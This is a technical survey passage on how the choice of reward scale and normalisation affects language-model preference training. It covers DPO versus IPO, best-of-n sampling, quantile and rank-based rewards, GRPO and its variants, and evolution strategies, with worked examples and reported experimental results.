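|---|---|---|---|
| log(q/(1 − q)) | 0.01 | 99 | 999 |
| log q | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| q | 0.61 | 1.63 | 1.65 |

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, every strictly increasing Ψ ranks the answers in the same order. Otherwise, the order can depend on Ψ because each answer's score is an average over comparison answers, just as transforming a reward can change the ranking of lotteries. Suppose answer A beats one comparison answer 99.9% of the time and another 40% of the time, while answer B beats each of them 90% of the time. If q is the probability of beating a given comparison answer, the average of log(q/(1 − q)) ranks A higher, at 3.25 to B's 2.20, but the average of q ranks B higher, at 90% to A's 70%.

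### When preferences are nearly certain

The choice of Ψ also separates two methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the KL solution in reverse. It replaces the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

β × [log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − log(π(b)/ρ(b))]

and adjusts π until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its optimum is the one for Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, uses Ψ(q) = q.

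If everyone prefers answer a to answer b, q is 1 and log(q/(1 − q)) is infinite. DPO's optimum then gives b no probability, however large β is. Under IPO, if a and b are the only answers and are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal probability of a is σ(0.5/β). This is 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

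Training data often contain near-certain preferences even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a and the data contain three independent judgements, there is a 51% chance that all three favour a. With one judgement per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous. Reward models face the same problem, but Azar and colleagues point out that in practice they don't fit such data perfectly, so the gaps between their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty keeps some effect. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

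Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three answers, A, B and C, and one comparison for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO ended up always choosing A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. DPO also drives the probability of an answer that never wins a comparison towards zero, and many answers in real data appear only once. Azar and colleagues ran only toy experiments and left tests on language models to later work.

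IPO trains the model to make the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other exceed the reference model's by a fixed amount, 1/(2β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that this increase may be too small to make the preferred answer the more likely one. With β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds by about 148, so if the reference model favoured the worse answer by 1,000 to 1, the trained model would still favour it by about 7 to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both answers could become far less likely than under the reference model while their ratio stays the same.

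## Methods that use only the ranking of rewards

A method that uses only the order of the rewards gives the same result whichever strictly increasing function is applied to them, so nobody has to choose one. This suits reward models, because the order of their scores is often more reliable than the gaps between them. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

### Best-of-n sampling

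The simplest such method is best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers and needs no training.

Let F(y) be the probability that an answer from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n answers scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two different answers tie, the probability of returning y is therefore

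F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Both terms depend only on the ranking. Suppose a poor, a fair and a good answer are equally likely. With n = 4, the system returns them 1%, 19% and 80% of the time, whether their scores r are −2, 1 and 4 or are replaced by r³ or log(r + 3). Under a KL penalty, the same three scorings led to three different policies. This invariance doesn't hold for functions that create ties, such as clipping, because the choice then depends on how the code breaks the ties.

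The distance from the reference model also has a simple formula. Suppose there are so many possible answers that ties and repeats almost never happen, and let u be the share of the reference model's answers that a given answer beats. For the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and the average of log u is −1/n, so

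KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every answer is very unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny for most long answers but may not be for one-word answers.

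Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n answers beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. Without ties, the rate is exactly n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 independent answers is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is then 80% with four samples and 99% with 100. These figures use the reward model's own scores to decide which answer wins, so they don't measure whether people would agree.

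Because the gaps between scores have no effect, n is the only setting that controls how strongly best-of-n favours high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gets finer control by picking one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). This gives up the invariance, since multiplying the scores by ten changes the probabilities. As n grows, the result approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = λ. In an example with three possible answers, ordinary best-of-n fell short of the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n was about 50.

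### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n sampling multiplies the cost of every answer by n. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, instead train a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have returned. They minimise the KL divergence from the trained model π to the best-of-n distribution. They also derive a simpler objective, a lower bound on the original one:

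(n − 1) × E[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖ρ),

where ρ is the reference model and the average is over the trained model's answers. Dividing by n − 1 gives the usual KL-penalised objective with log F⁻(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). When ties are negligible, its optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y) × F⁻(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the best-of-n distribution itself.

The reward model's scores enter the objective only through F⁻, so the objective keeps the invariance. The number n now has the role of β. As n approaches 1, the optimal policy approaches the reference model, and as n grows without limit, only the top-ranked answer keeps any probability.

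Computing F⁻ exactly would require scoring every possible answer, so Amini and colleagues estimate it from a sample of the reference model's answers. They trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and compared several methods at many strengths. They then identified the runs that no other run beat on both closeness to the reference model and quality. Their method produced half of these runs, whether quality was measured by win rate or average reward. DPO produced 42% on one measure and 10% on the other, and PPO with the ordinary objective produced 4% and 33%. Best-of-n sampling itself still did better than any trained model. Fine-tuning on answers that best-of-n had selected gave a poor trade-off between closeness and quality.

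### Quantile rewards

The share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer is that answer's quantile. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the quantile itself as the reward, where Amini and colleagues use a logarithm. Their method, QRPO, takes advantage of the fact that the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. The constant Z in the optimal policy under a KL penalty is then known exactly:

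Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

DPO has to train on pairs of answers because Z is normally unknown and cancels only when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Because Z is known in QRPO, the method can train on one answer at a time, adjusting the model until β log(π/ρ) equals the quantile minus β log Z. Estimating Z from raw rewards is often infeasible. For example, if the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate needs more than 10⁴⁰ sampled answers per prompt. Using quantiles also removes the reward's original units, which makes values of β comparable between tasks.

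The quantile estimates can be very rough. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. With one reference answer, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the reward shows only whether the training answer did at least as well as that answer. One reference answer was enough when a stronger model had written the training answers, but more gave better results when the reference model had written them.

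On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, and REBEL, which trains on raw differences in reward, reached 26.1%. Unlike QRPO, REBEL also trains on pairs, so its lower score may not be due to using raw rewards instead of quantiles.

Applying an increasing function to the raw score leaves the quantile unchanged, but applying a function to the quantile itself changes the gaps between rewards, and so changes the optimal policy. Matrenok and colleagues proved that the choice of function matters less as β shrinks, provided that the function is smooth and has a finite value and a non-zero slope at a quantile of 1, and that the engineer rescales β in proportion to that slope. The KL divergence between the optimal policies for two such functions then shrinks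 at least in proportion to β.

A small β moves nearly all the probability to answers near the top, a range short enough that any smooth curve is almost straight. The quantile and its logarithm both have a slope of 1 at the top, so they lead to similar policies without rescaling. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the reference model's top 10% of answers 63% of its probability under the quantile and 69% under its logarithm. With β = 0.01, the shares for the top 1% are 63% and 64%.

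The result assumes that the reward takes so many values that it is practically continuous, and it applies only to the optimal policy. In preliminary experiments, training on the logarithm worked slightly worse than training on the quantile. Matrenok and colleagues attribute such differences to the path of training, since real runs rarely reach the optimum.

### Choosing a new scale for the ranks

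Once a method discards the original gaps between rewards, an engineer can choose new ones to suit a purpose. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) first calibrate the reward by replacing each answer's score with the probability that the answer scores higher than one from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. They prove that applying any strictly increasing function to the original score leaves the calibrated reward, u, unchanged. They then transform u with a function that depends on how people will use the trained model.

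If users will see the best of four answers, a model that sometimes writes excellent answers is more useful than one that always writes fairly good ones. A function that gets steeper towards the top favours the first kind of model, just as squaring rewards favours gambles. Balashankar and colleagues found that exp(10u) was close to the best possible choice for this case. With this function, moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 8,100 times as much as moving from the bottom to the 10th percentile.

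The opposite shape suits safety, because an attacker can keep asking until the model gives a harmful answer, so only the worst answer counts. −exp(−10u) worked well when the attacker had four attempts. Using u unchanged is best for the win rate of a single answer, and the logarithm of u is almost as good, but neither was best for the other two cases.

Balashankar and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 model, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Compared with the strongest alternative, the chosen functions raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. For harmlessness, they raised the win rate of the worst of four answers by up to 5%. The calibration used 100 reference answers per prompt, which by the paper's error bound gives a 95% chance that every estimated u for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. An error of 0.14 is large for a function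 as steep as exp(10u), so the gains may depend on averaging over many prompts.

### Evenly spaced ranks within a group

The methods above rank an answer against the reference model. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank it against other answers from the model in training. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, is GRPO with ranks in place of standardised rewards (distances from the group's mean in standard deviations). It gives the answer with rank k in a group of G, where the best has rank 1, the advantage

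2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1).

In a group of eight, the advantages are always 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The reward affects the update only through these advantages, so applying a strictly increasing function to the reward changes nothing in the training run, given the same random choices. Under GOPO, such a change therefore preserves both the learned policy and the optimal one.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight answers. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and open-ended chat (UltraChat). The reward model was Skywork, except for the smallest model's chat training, which used QRM. GPT-5 compared GOPO's answers with GRPO's after equal numbers of training steps. The table gives GOPO's win rate, averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the lowest and highest single results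 in brackets.

| Model | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% (51–62%) | 51% (47–57%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% (46–60%) | 53% (47–60%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% (52–61%) | 53% (46–59%) |

The advantage is small but fairly consistent, and clearest for summaries. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point its answers won 50–53% of comparisons with those of the final GRPO model. On a third task, following instructions that a program can check, the smallest model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

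The gain may come partly from larger updates and not from ranks. The mean squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO. In GOPO it is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

which is 1.71 for a group of eight, so a typical advantage is about 1.31 times as large. Choi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the random part of the squared gradient grows by the same factor of 1.71. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of this increase, but not its effect on the balance with the KL penalty. Larger advantages with the same β act like a β that is 24% smaller. GOPO did move away from the starting model faster, and Choi and colleagues themselves connect this with its faster learning.

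If the difference is only in speed, it should fade as GRPO catches up. On summaries, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate did fall, from 55–59% at the first three checkpoints to 51% at the last, but the other two models still had about 56% at the end. A test using ranks from 1.53 to −1.53 could separate the two explanations, because those ranks would have the same mean square as GRPO's advantages, but the published comparisons use only the standard versions.

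### Rank-based evolution strategies

Evolution strategies rank whole models instead of answers. They add random noise to a model's parameters to make variants, score each variant on a set of tasks, and move the parameters in the direction of the noise that produced the better variants. The change in the parameters is proportional to the average of wⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is the noise in variant j and wⱼ is the weight given to that variant.

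The designers of two well-known families of these methods, CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies, made invariance to increasing functions an explicit aim, and achieved it by basing the weights on ranks. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies evolution strategies to language models, includes a typical version. The worst of N variants has rank 0 and the best has rank N − 1, and the weight is

2 × rank/(N − 1) − 1,

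which runs from −1 to 1 in equal steps.

This invariance covers functions applied to a variant's total or average score, but not those applied to each task's reward, because they can change the order of the totals, as with rewards summed over time. Ranking whole models also keeps some information about magnitude, because task rewards are combined before the ranking, so a large improvement on one task can outweigh several small losses on others.

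Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies can adjust every parameter of a model with billions of parameters without computing gradients, though researchers had long assumed the method couldn't handle models that large. It needs only a score for each variant of the model, which helps when the score depends on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to reward agreement between a model's answer to a question and a separate statement about its own knowledge. That paper uses standardised scores instead of ranks, and *EA4LLM* offers them as an alternative, so recent work on language models doesn't always keep the full invariance that ranks give.

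Standardising the scores in a population of two keeps only their order, because the two scores always become +1 and −1. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this case by training three Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and on classifying questions. Each member of their population was a pair of variants, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted, and its score was the difference in accuracy between them. Accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations of model and task when the scores were standardised, but with raw differences it rose in five and held steady in the sixth.

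Cho and Han's explanation is that raw updates shrink when the differences are small, while standardised updates stay the same size even when the differences are mostly noise. Subtracting the mean may also have done harm. For example, if the two pairs show improvements of 3/16 and 1/16, their standardised scores are +1 and −1, so the update moves against the second change even though it helped. Removing the standardisation fixed both problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse came from losing the magnitudes. Both problems may be less severe in a larger population.

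### Near ties and poor groups

Suppose four answers score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 5.02. GOPO gives them advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 4. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, a gap of 0.01 means people would prefer the better answer 50.2% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Choi and colleagues see amplifying small differences as a strength, because they trust the order of the scores more than the size of the gaps. But the order is least reliable when answers are nearly equal. If noise swaps two neighboring answers, training favors the worse one by a full rank. Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of ranking error.

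Ranks also don't show how good a group is overall. In a group of eight, GOPO always reinforces four answers, even if all eight are bad. *CoRPO* (2025) raises a similar objection to GRPO with graded rewards, where a wrong answer can get a positive advantage by being less wrong than the others. With right-or-wrong rewards, GOPO would also need a rule for ties. Without one, eight correct answers would get advantages from 2 to −2 in an arbitrary order.

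### Win rate against expected reward

When outcomes are uncertain, comparing options by the ranking of their rewards instead of the mean can change which option is best. Suppose a system can choose between a certain reward of 3 and a 40% chance of 10 (otherwise 0). The gamble has the higher mean reward, 4, but the certain option gives the higher reward 60% of the time.

Under quantile rewards, the sure option scores higher than the gamble here. If the reference model chooses each option half the time, the outcomes 0, 3 and 10 have calibrated rewards of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.90, counting ties as half. The gamble then averages 0.45 and the sure option 0.55. In general, the win rate against a fixed reference model is the average of the calibrated reward. Judging by win rate therefore amounts to choosing a particular increasing function of the reward, and the shape of that function depends on what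 the reference model usually produces.

Without a fixed opponent, win rates may not rank options consistently. Suppose option A always gets a reward of 3, B has a 60% chance of getting 4 and otherwise gets 0, and C has a 40% chance of getting 5 and otherwise gets 1. B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 64% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. In GOPO, an answer's opponents are other answers from the model being trained, so the option GOPO favours can change as the model changes.

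The choice of measure also affects whether best-of-n sampling counts as a good method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, respond to a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues, who judged best-of-n by expected true reward. By Sriraman and Block's account, Huang and colleagues assumed that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the reference model's answers. They proved that best-of-n is then not optimal in general, because with a large n it increasingly selects answers that the reward model scores too highly. A more complicated version, which penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model, is optimal. With right-or-wrong rewards, ordinary best-of-n is already optimal if n is well chosen. In practice, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the complicated version, or needed fewer samples to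 do as well.

Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n by win rate instead. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two of the reference model's answers. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores changes neither this measure nor best-of-n's choice, whereas even doubling the scores changes the squared error. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this standard, and that Huang and colleagues' alternative can be arbitrarily worse. Performance still declines when n is too large, so they propose a different penalty on unlikely answers that prevents this decline.

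The two analyses can both be correct because they make different assumptions about the reward model and measure different things. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, with a true reward of −1,000, and the others have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reward model puts the disastrous answers at the top and ranks the rest correctly. It orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, which is nearly perfect by Sriraman and Block's measure, but its mean squared error is about 1,000.

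With n = 10, the system returns a disastrous answer 1% of the time. Its win rate against the reference model is still 90%, but its expected reward is about −9, compared with −0.5 for the reference model. With n = 1,000, it returns a disastrous answer 63% of the time, and the win rate falls to 37%.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural standard when people supply only comparisons, because there may then be no true numerical reward beyond the order of the outcomes. But how often people disagree can carry some information about the size of the gaps in reward between outcomes. And when the reward measures a real quantity, such as money lost or patients harmed, a policy can have a high win rate and still have a bad average.

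## Normalising rewards within a group of sampled answers

Rank-based methods discard the size of every gap between rewards. GRPO, the usual method for training language models on reasoning problems, discards less. In symbols, answer i in a group of G gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation. This keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within the group but not their overall size.

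To see why, replace every reward r in the group with cr + d, where c is positive. The mean becomes cm + d and the standard deviation becomes cs, so the new advantage is

((crᵢ + d) − (cm + d)) / (cs) = (rᵢ − m) / s.

Rewards affect the update only through the advantages, so a positive affine transformation leaves the whole training run unchanged, given the same random choices. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds even if c and d differ from one group to the next. For example, if a reward model spreads its scores ten times as widely on poems as on physics questions, GRPO trains the same policy as if the spreads were equal.

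The KL penalty is usually a separate term in GRPO's loss, so multiplying the rewards by ten no longer acts like dividing β by ten. But dividing by s changes the balance between reward and penalty for that prompt in the same way as multiplying β by s. The penalty is therefore relatively weak on prompts whose answers all score about the same.

### Other increasing functions

Applying an increasing function to the rewards can change GRPO's advantages. The table gives the advantages of four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10, before and after three transformations.

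| Scoring | Lowest | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| 10r + 50 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| log r | −1.22 | −0.40 | +0.09 | 1.53 |
| r³ | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.54 | 1.73 |

On the original scale, the answer with reward 3 is below the mean of 4, so training discourages it. Taking logarithms brings the top reward closer to the others, and the mean becomes 1.02. The answer's reward becomes log 3, or 1.10, which is just above the mean, so training now encourages it. This reversal comes from subtracting the mean, so leaving out the division by s wouldn't prevent it.

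Cubing the rewards raises the best answer's reward so far above the rest that the other three answers get nearly equal advantages, and training hardly distinguishes a reward of 3 from a reward of 1.

### Two values, or two answers

Right-or-wrong rewards take only two values, and any strictly increasing function acts on two values as a positive affine transformation, so applying one doesn't change GRPO's normalised rewards. If k of the G answers are right, each right answer has a normalised reward of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)), whatever the two original rewards are. With two right answers out of eight, these are 1.73 and −0.58.

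This holds for any group with exactly two different rewards, even if the reward can take other values in other groups. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with abstentions, a group of only wrong answers and abstentions gives the same update whether abstaining earns −0.5, 0 or +0.5. The reward for abstaining changes the update only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.125, 0.25 or 0.375 respectively. Abstaining earns less than the mean at the two lower settings, so training discourages it, and more than the mean at the highest, so training encourages it.

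In groups of two, changing the reward also has no effect on the advantages as long as the ranking of the two answers stays the same. As with a population of two in evolution strategies, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.001 or 1,000.

Subtracting the mean also removes anything that adds the same amount to both rewards, which can cancel an incentive for variety. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the spread of people's answers to opinion surveys, with a penalty for sampling the same answer twice. With two samples per question, both answers get the same penalty, so subtracting the mean removes it. The model collapsed onto the most popular answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's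 reward instead lowered the error to 0.08. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so subtracting the mean was enough to cause the collapse.

### The small constant and groups without differences

In practice the denominator is s + ε, with a small constant ε like the one in Adam. Adding a constant to the rewards still leaves the normalised rewards unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by c now has the same effect as dividing ε by c. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that exact invariance to scale requires ε = 0.

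With ε = 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the constant shrinks the advantages by only 0.02%. If the rewards become 10,000 times smaller, the advantages are a third of what they would be without the constant.

When all rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing. A strictly increasing function can't change this, but clipping can silence a group by making different rewards equal. If the model answers correctly with probability p, all G answers get the same mark with probability

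p^G + (1 − p)^G.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would give no update, and with groups of 64, 17% would still give none. One remedy is dynamic sampling, used in a method called DAPO, which discards these groups and samples others until the batch is full.

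### Near ties

A group of equal rewards is silent, but a group of almost equal rewards is as loud as any other. Lin and colleagues, who train agents to answer questions about very large photos by zooming in, give an example. Suppose all 12 answers in a group are right, but one used an extra zoom and loses a small amount δ. The mean falls by δ/12, which leaves that answer 11δ/12 below it. The standard deviation is δ√11/12, so the advantage is

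−(11δ/12) / (δ√11/12) = −√11 = −3.32.

δ cancels out, so its size does not affect the result. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1, so training pushes harder against the extra zoom than against that mistake. A single wrong answer among 11 right ones would also get −3.32. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives −3.18 instead of −3.32.

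An answer with the same small flaw can even get a positive advantage if another answer in the group is much worse. Suppose δ is 0.01 and one of the other 11 answers is wrong. The mean falls to about 0.92, and the answer with the extra zoom gets an advantage of +0.27. The constant ε does little to stop normalisation from magnifying a small penalty unless δ is tiny. With ε = 0.0001 and the other 11 answers all correct, a penalty of 0.001 still produces an advantage of −2.4.

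Lin and colleagues address this by dividing every advantage in a training batch by the same number. A penalty of 0.01 then has a hundredth of the effect of a penalty of 1, wherever it occurs. Rewards can still be multiplied by a constant without harm, provided the constant is the same for every prompt. Their experiments rewarded only correct answers, so they don't measure how much harm near ties do in practice.

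The harm is probably greatest when the differences are mostly noise, because standardising gives noise full weight, as Cho and Han suspected in evolution strategies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the resulting squared error in each prompt's gradient. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so for the same amount of noise, a spread ten times narrower raises it a hundredfold. Consistent with this, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise.

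### Trade-offs between prompts

With right-or-wrong rewards, the division has no effect on which answers to a prompt training favours, but it changes how much each prompt counts. Let p be the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. On average, the plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) moves the parameters along ∇p. In a large group the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO moves them along

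∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Rejection sampling trains only on the right answers and gives them equal weight, which leads to ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. Davis and Recht derived all three objectives in this way. They also showed that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give approximately the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and gave a recipe for approximating any other smooth increasing function.

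The slope of each function is the weight that the method gives to a small increase in p.

| Method | Approximate objective | Weight at p = 0.02 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 7.1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |

So GRPO favours very easy prompts as well as very hard ones, while rejection sampling favours only the hard ones.

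These weights multiply ∇p, which is itself usually small when p is near 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as loudest about prompts that are almost decided. That is true of single advantages but not of the whole update. Bay and Yearick proved that a group's average update is exactly

s × (average ∇ log π of the right answers − average ∇ log π of the wrong answers).

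In a group of eight, s is 0.5 when four answers are right and 0.33 when only one is. If the two averages differ by the same amount in both groups, the update is 1.5 times as large for the evenly split group. Without the division, the multiplier is s², and that group's update is 2.3 times as large.

The table's weights also assume large groups. At p = 0.02, a group of eight has an 85% chance of containing no right answer. Averaging over groups of eight lowers GRPO's weight from 7.1 to 2.6 and rejection sampling's from 50 to 7.5, while the weights at p = 0.5 hardly change. A larger ε also reduces the extra weight GRPO gives to prompts with p near 0 or 1, because the denominator then varies less from group to group. Davis and Recht found that the objective moves towards plain p as ε grows.

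For a single prompt, the order rule applies to p, so the choice of function makes no difference to the best policy. Nor does it matter, as before, if the model can learn to answer every prompt correctly. But real prompts share parameters, and improving on one can cost accuracy on another. Suppose training could lead to any of three models, with these success rates on two prompts:

| Success rates | Average p | Average 2 arcsin √p | Average log p |
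|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 2% | **0.41** | 1.25 | −2.07 |
| 64% and 12% | 0.38 | **1.28** | −1.28 |
| 35% and 30% | 0.325 | 1.21 | **−1.13** |

Each of the three objectives scores a different model highest, although all three rank success rates on any one prompt identically. The disagreement arises from applying a curved transformation before averaging over prompts, just as it can when averaging over chance events. Davis and Recht compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

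### Removing the standard deviation

In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which leaves out the division by s and uses rᵢ − m as the advantage. This makes plain p the objective again but loses the invariance to scale. Dr. GRPO also stops averaging each answer's loss over its length, which in standard GRPO gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. Because of this second change, comparisons between the two methods don't always isolate the effect of dividing by s.

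Bay and Yearick calculated how the division redistributes training among their mathematics problems. In very large groups, prompts that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time get 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%.

The same simulation followed 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with division by s and 88% without it. But each prompt had its own parameter, so there were no trade-offs between prompts, only differences in speed. Some of the gap may come from larger steps, because s is never above 0.5 when rewards are 0 and 1, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage.

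Results on language models are mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics for 80 steps. Two runs of Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead is smaller than the difference between its two runs, and the paper concludes that the choice between the two methods hardly matters at this scale.

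Lin and colleagues' experiments show larger differences. They trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions about photos. The data, reward and number of steps were the same, and only the divisor changed. One version divided by each group's standard deviation and the other by a common number for the whole batch. Some tests used sets of three nearly identical photos with different correct answers, and the model had to get all three right.

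| Test | Batch divisor | Group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photo sets, 0.5 megapixels | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Edited photo sets, full resolution | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| Unedited photo sets, 1 megapixel | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, full resolution | 64.1% | 60.6% |
| MMStar, full resolution | 78.8% | 75.1% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gave better results on the photo sets at every resolution, but worse results in 13 of 14 comparisons on general single-image benchmarks. The agent trained this way zoomed in two or three times per image, while the agent trained with Lin and colleagues' full method zoomed in once. More zooming would help most when the first view is small, which fits the large gains at low resolution, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

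Removing the division can also stop a model from learning a required format. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76.3% to 0% when the division was removed. *GDPO* suggests that removing it made training unstable.

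### Dividing by the mean

Instead of removing the divisor, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the standard deviation with the group's mean reward. With one right answer out of eight, the right answer then gets +7 and each wrong one −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. The aim is to approach log p, which equals

−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The first term, −(1 − p), equals p − 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises p, uses only that term of the series. The paper proves that averaging over the right answers among N samples optimises the first N terms (N − 1 in the practical version, which subtracts a baseline). Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

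This helped most where success was rare or training was long. On randomly generated mazes, a small model trained this way with 16 samples per maze did better than one trained by GRPO with 128. On school mathematics, a model with 360 million parameters at first improved more slowly than the same model trained by GRPO, but it overtook the GRPO model after about 30 passes through the data and scored higher at the end.

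The paper also reports results for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained with its method on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They matched or beat models trained with GRPO on all four main benchmarks. When a perfect checker could pick out a right answer from many attempts, they needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models. The advantage probably comes partly from giving easy prompts less weight than GRPO does. The paper conjectures that GRPO's heavy weighting of these prompts contributes to its loss of variety.

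Other tests have found less benefit from dividing by the mean. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports no consistent gain, though 80 steps may be too few for a method that starts slowly. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, divided by the mean when training a model that writes and solves its own programming problems. Early runs, which weren't a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the standard deviation, and Yang chose the mean for theoretical reasons.

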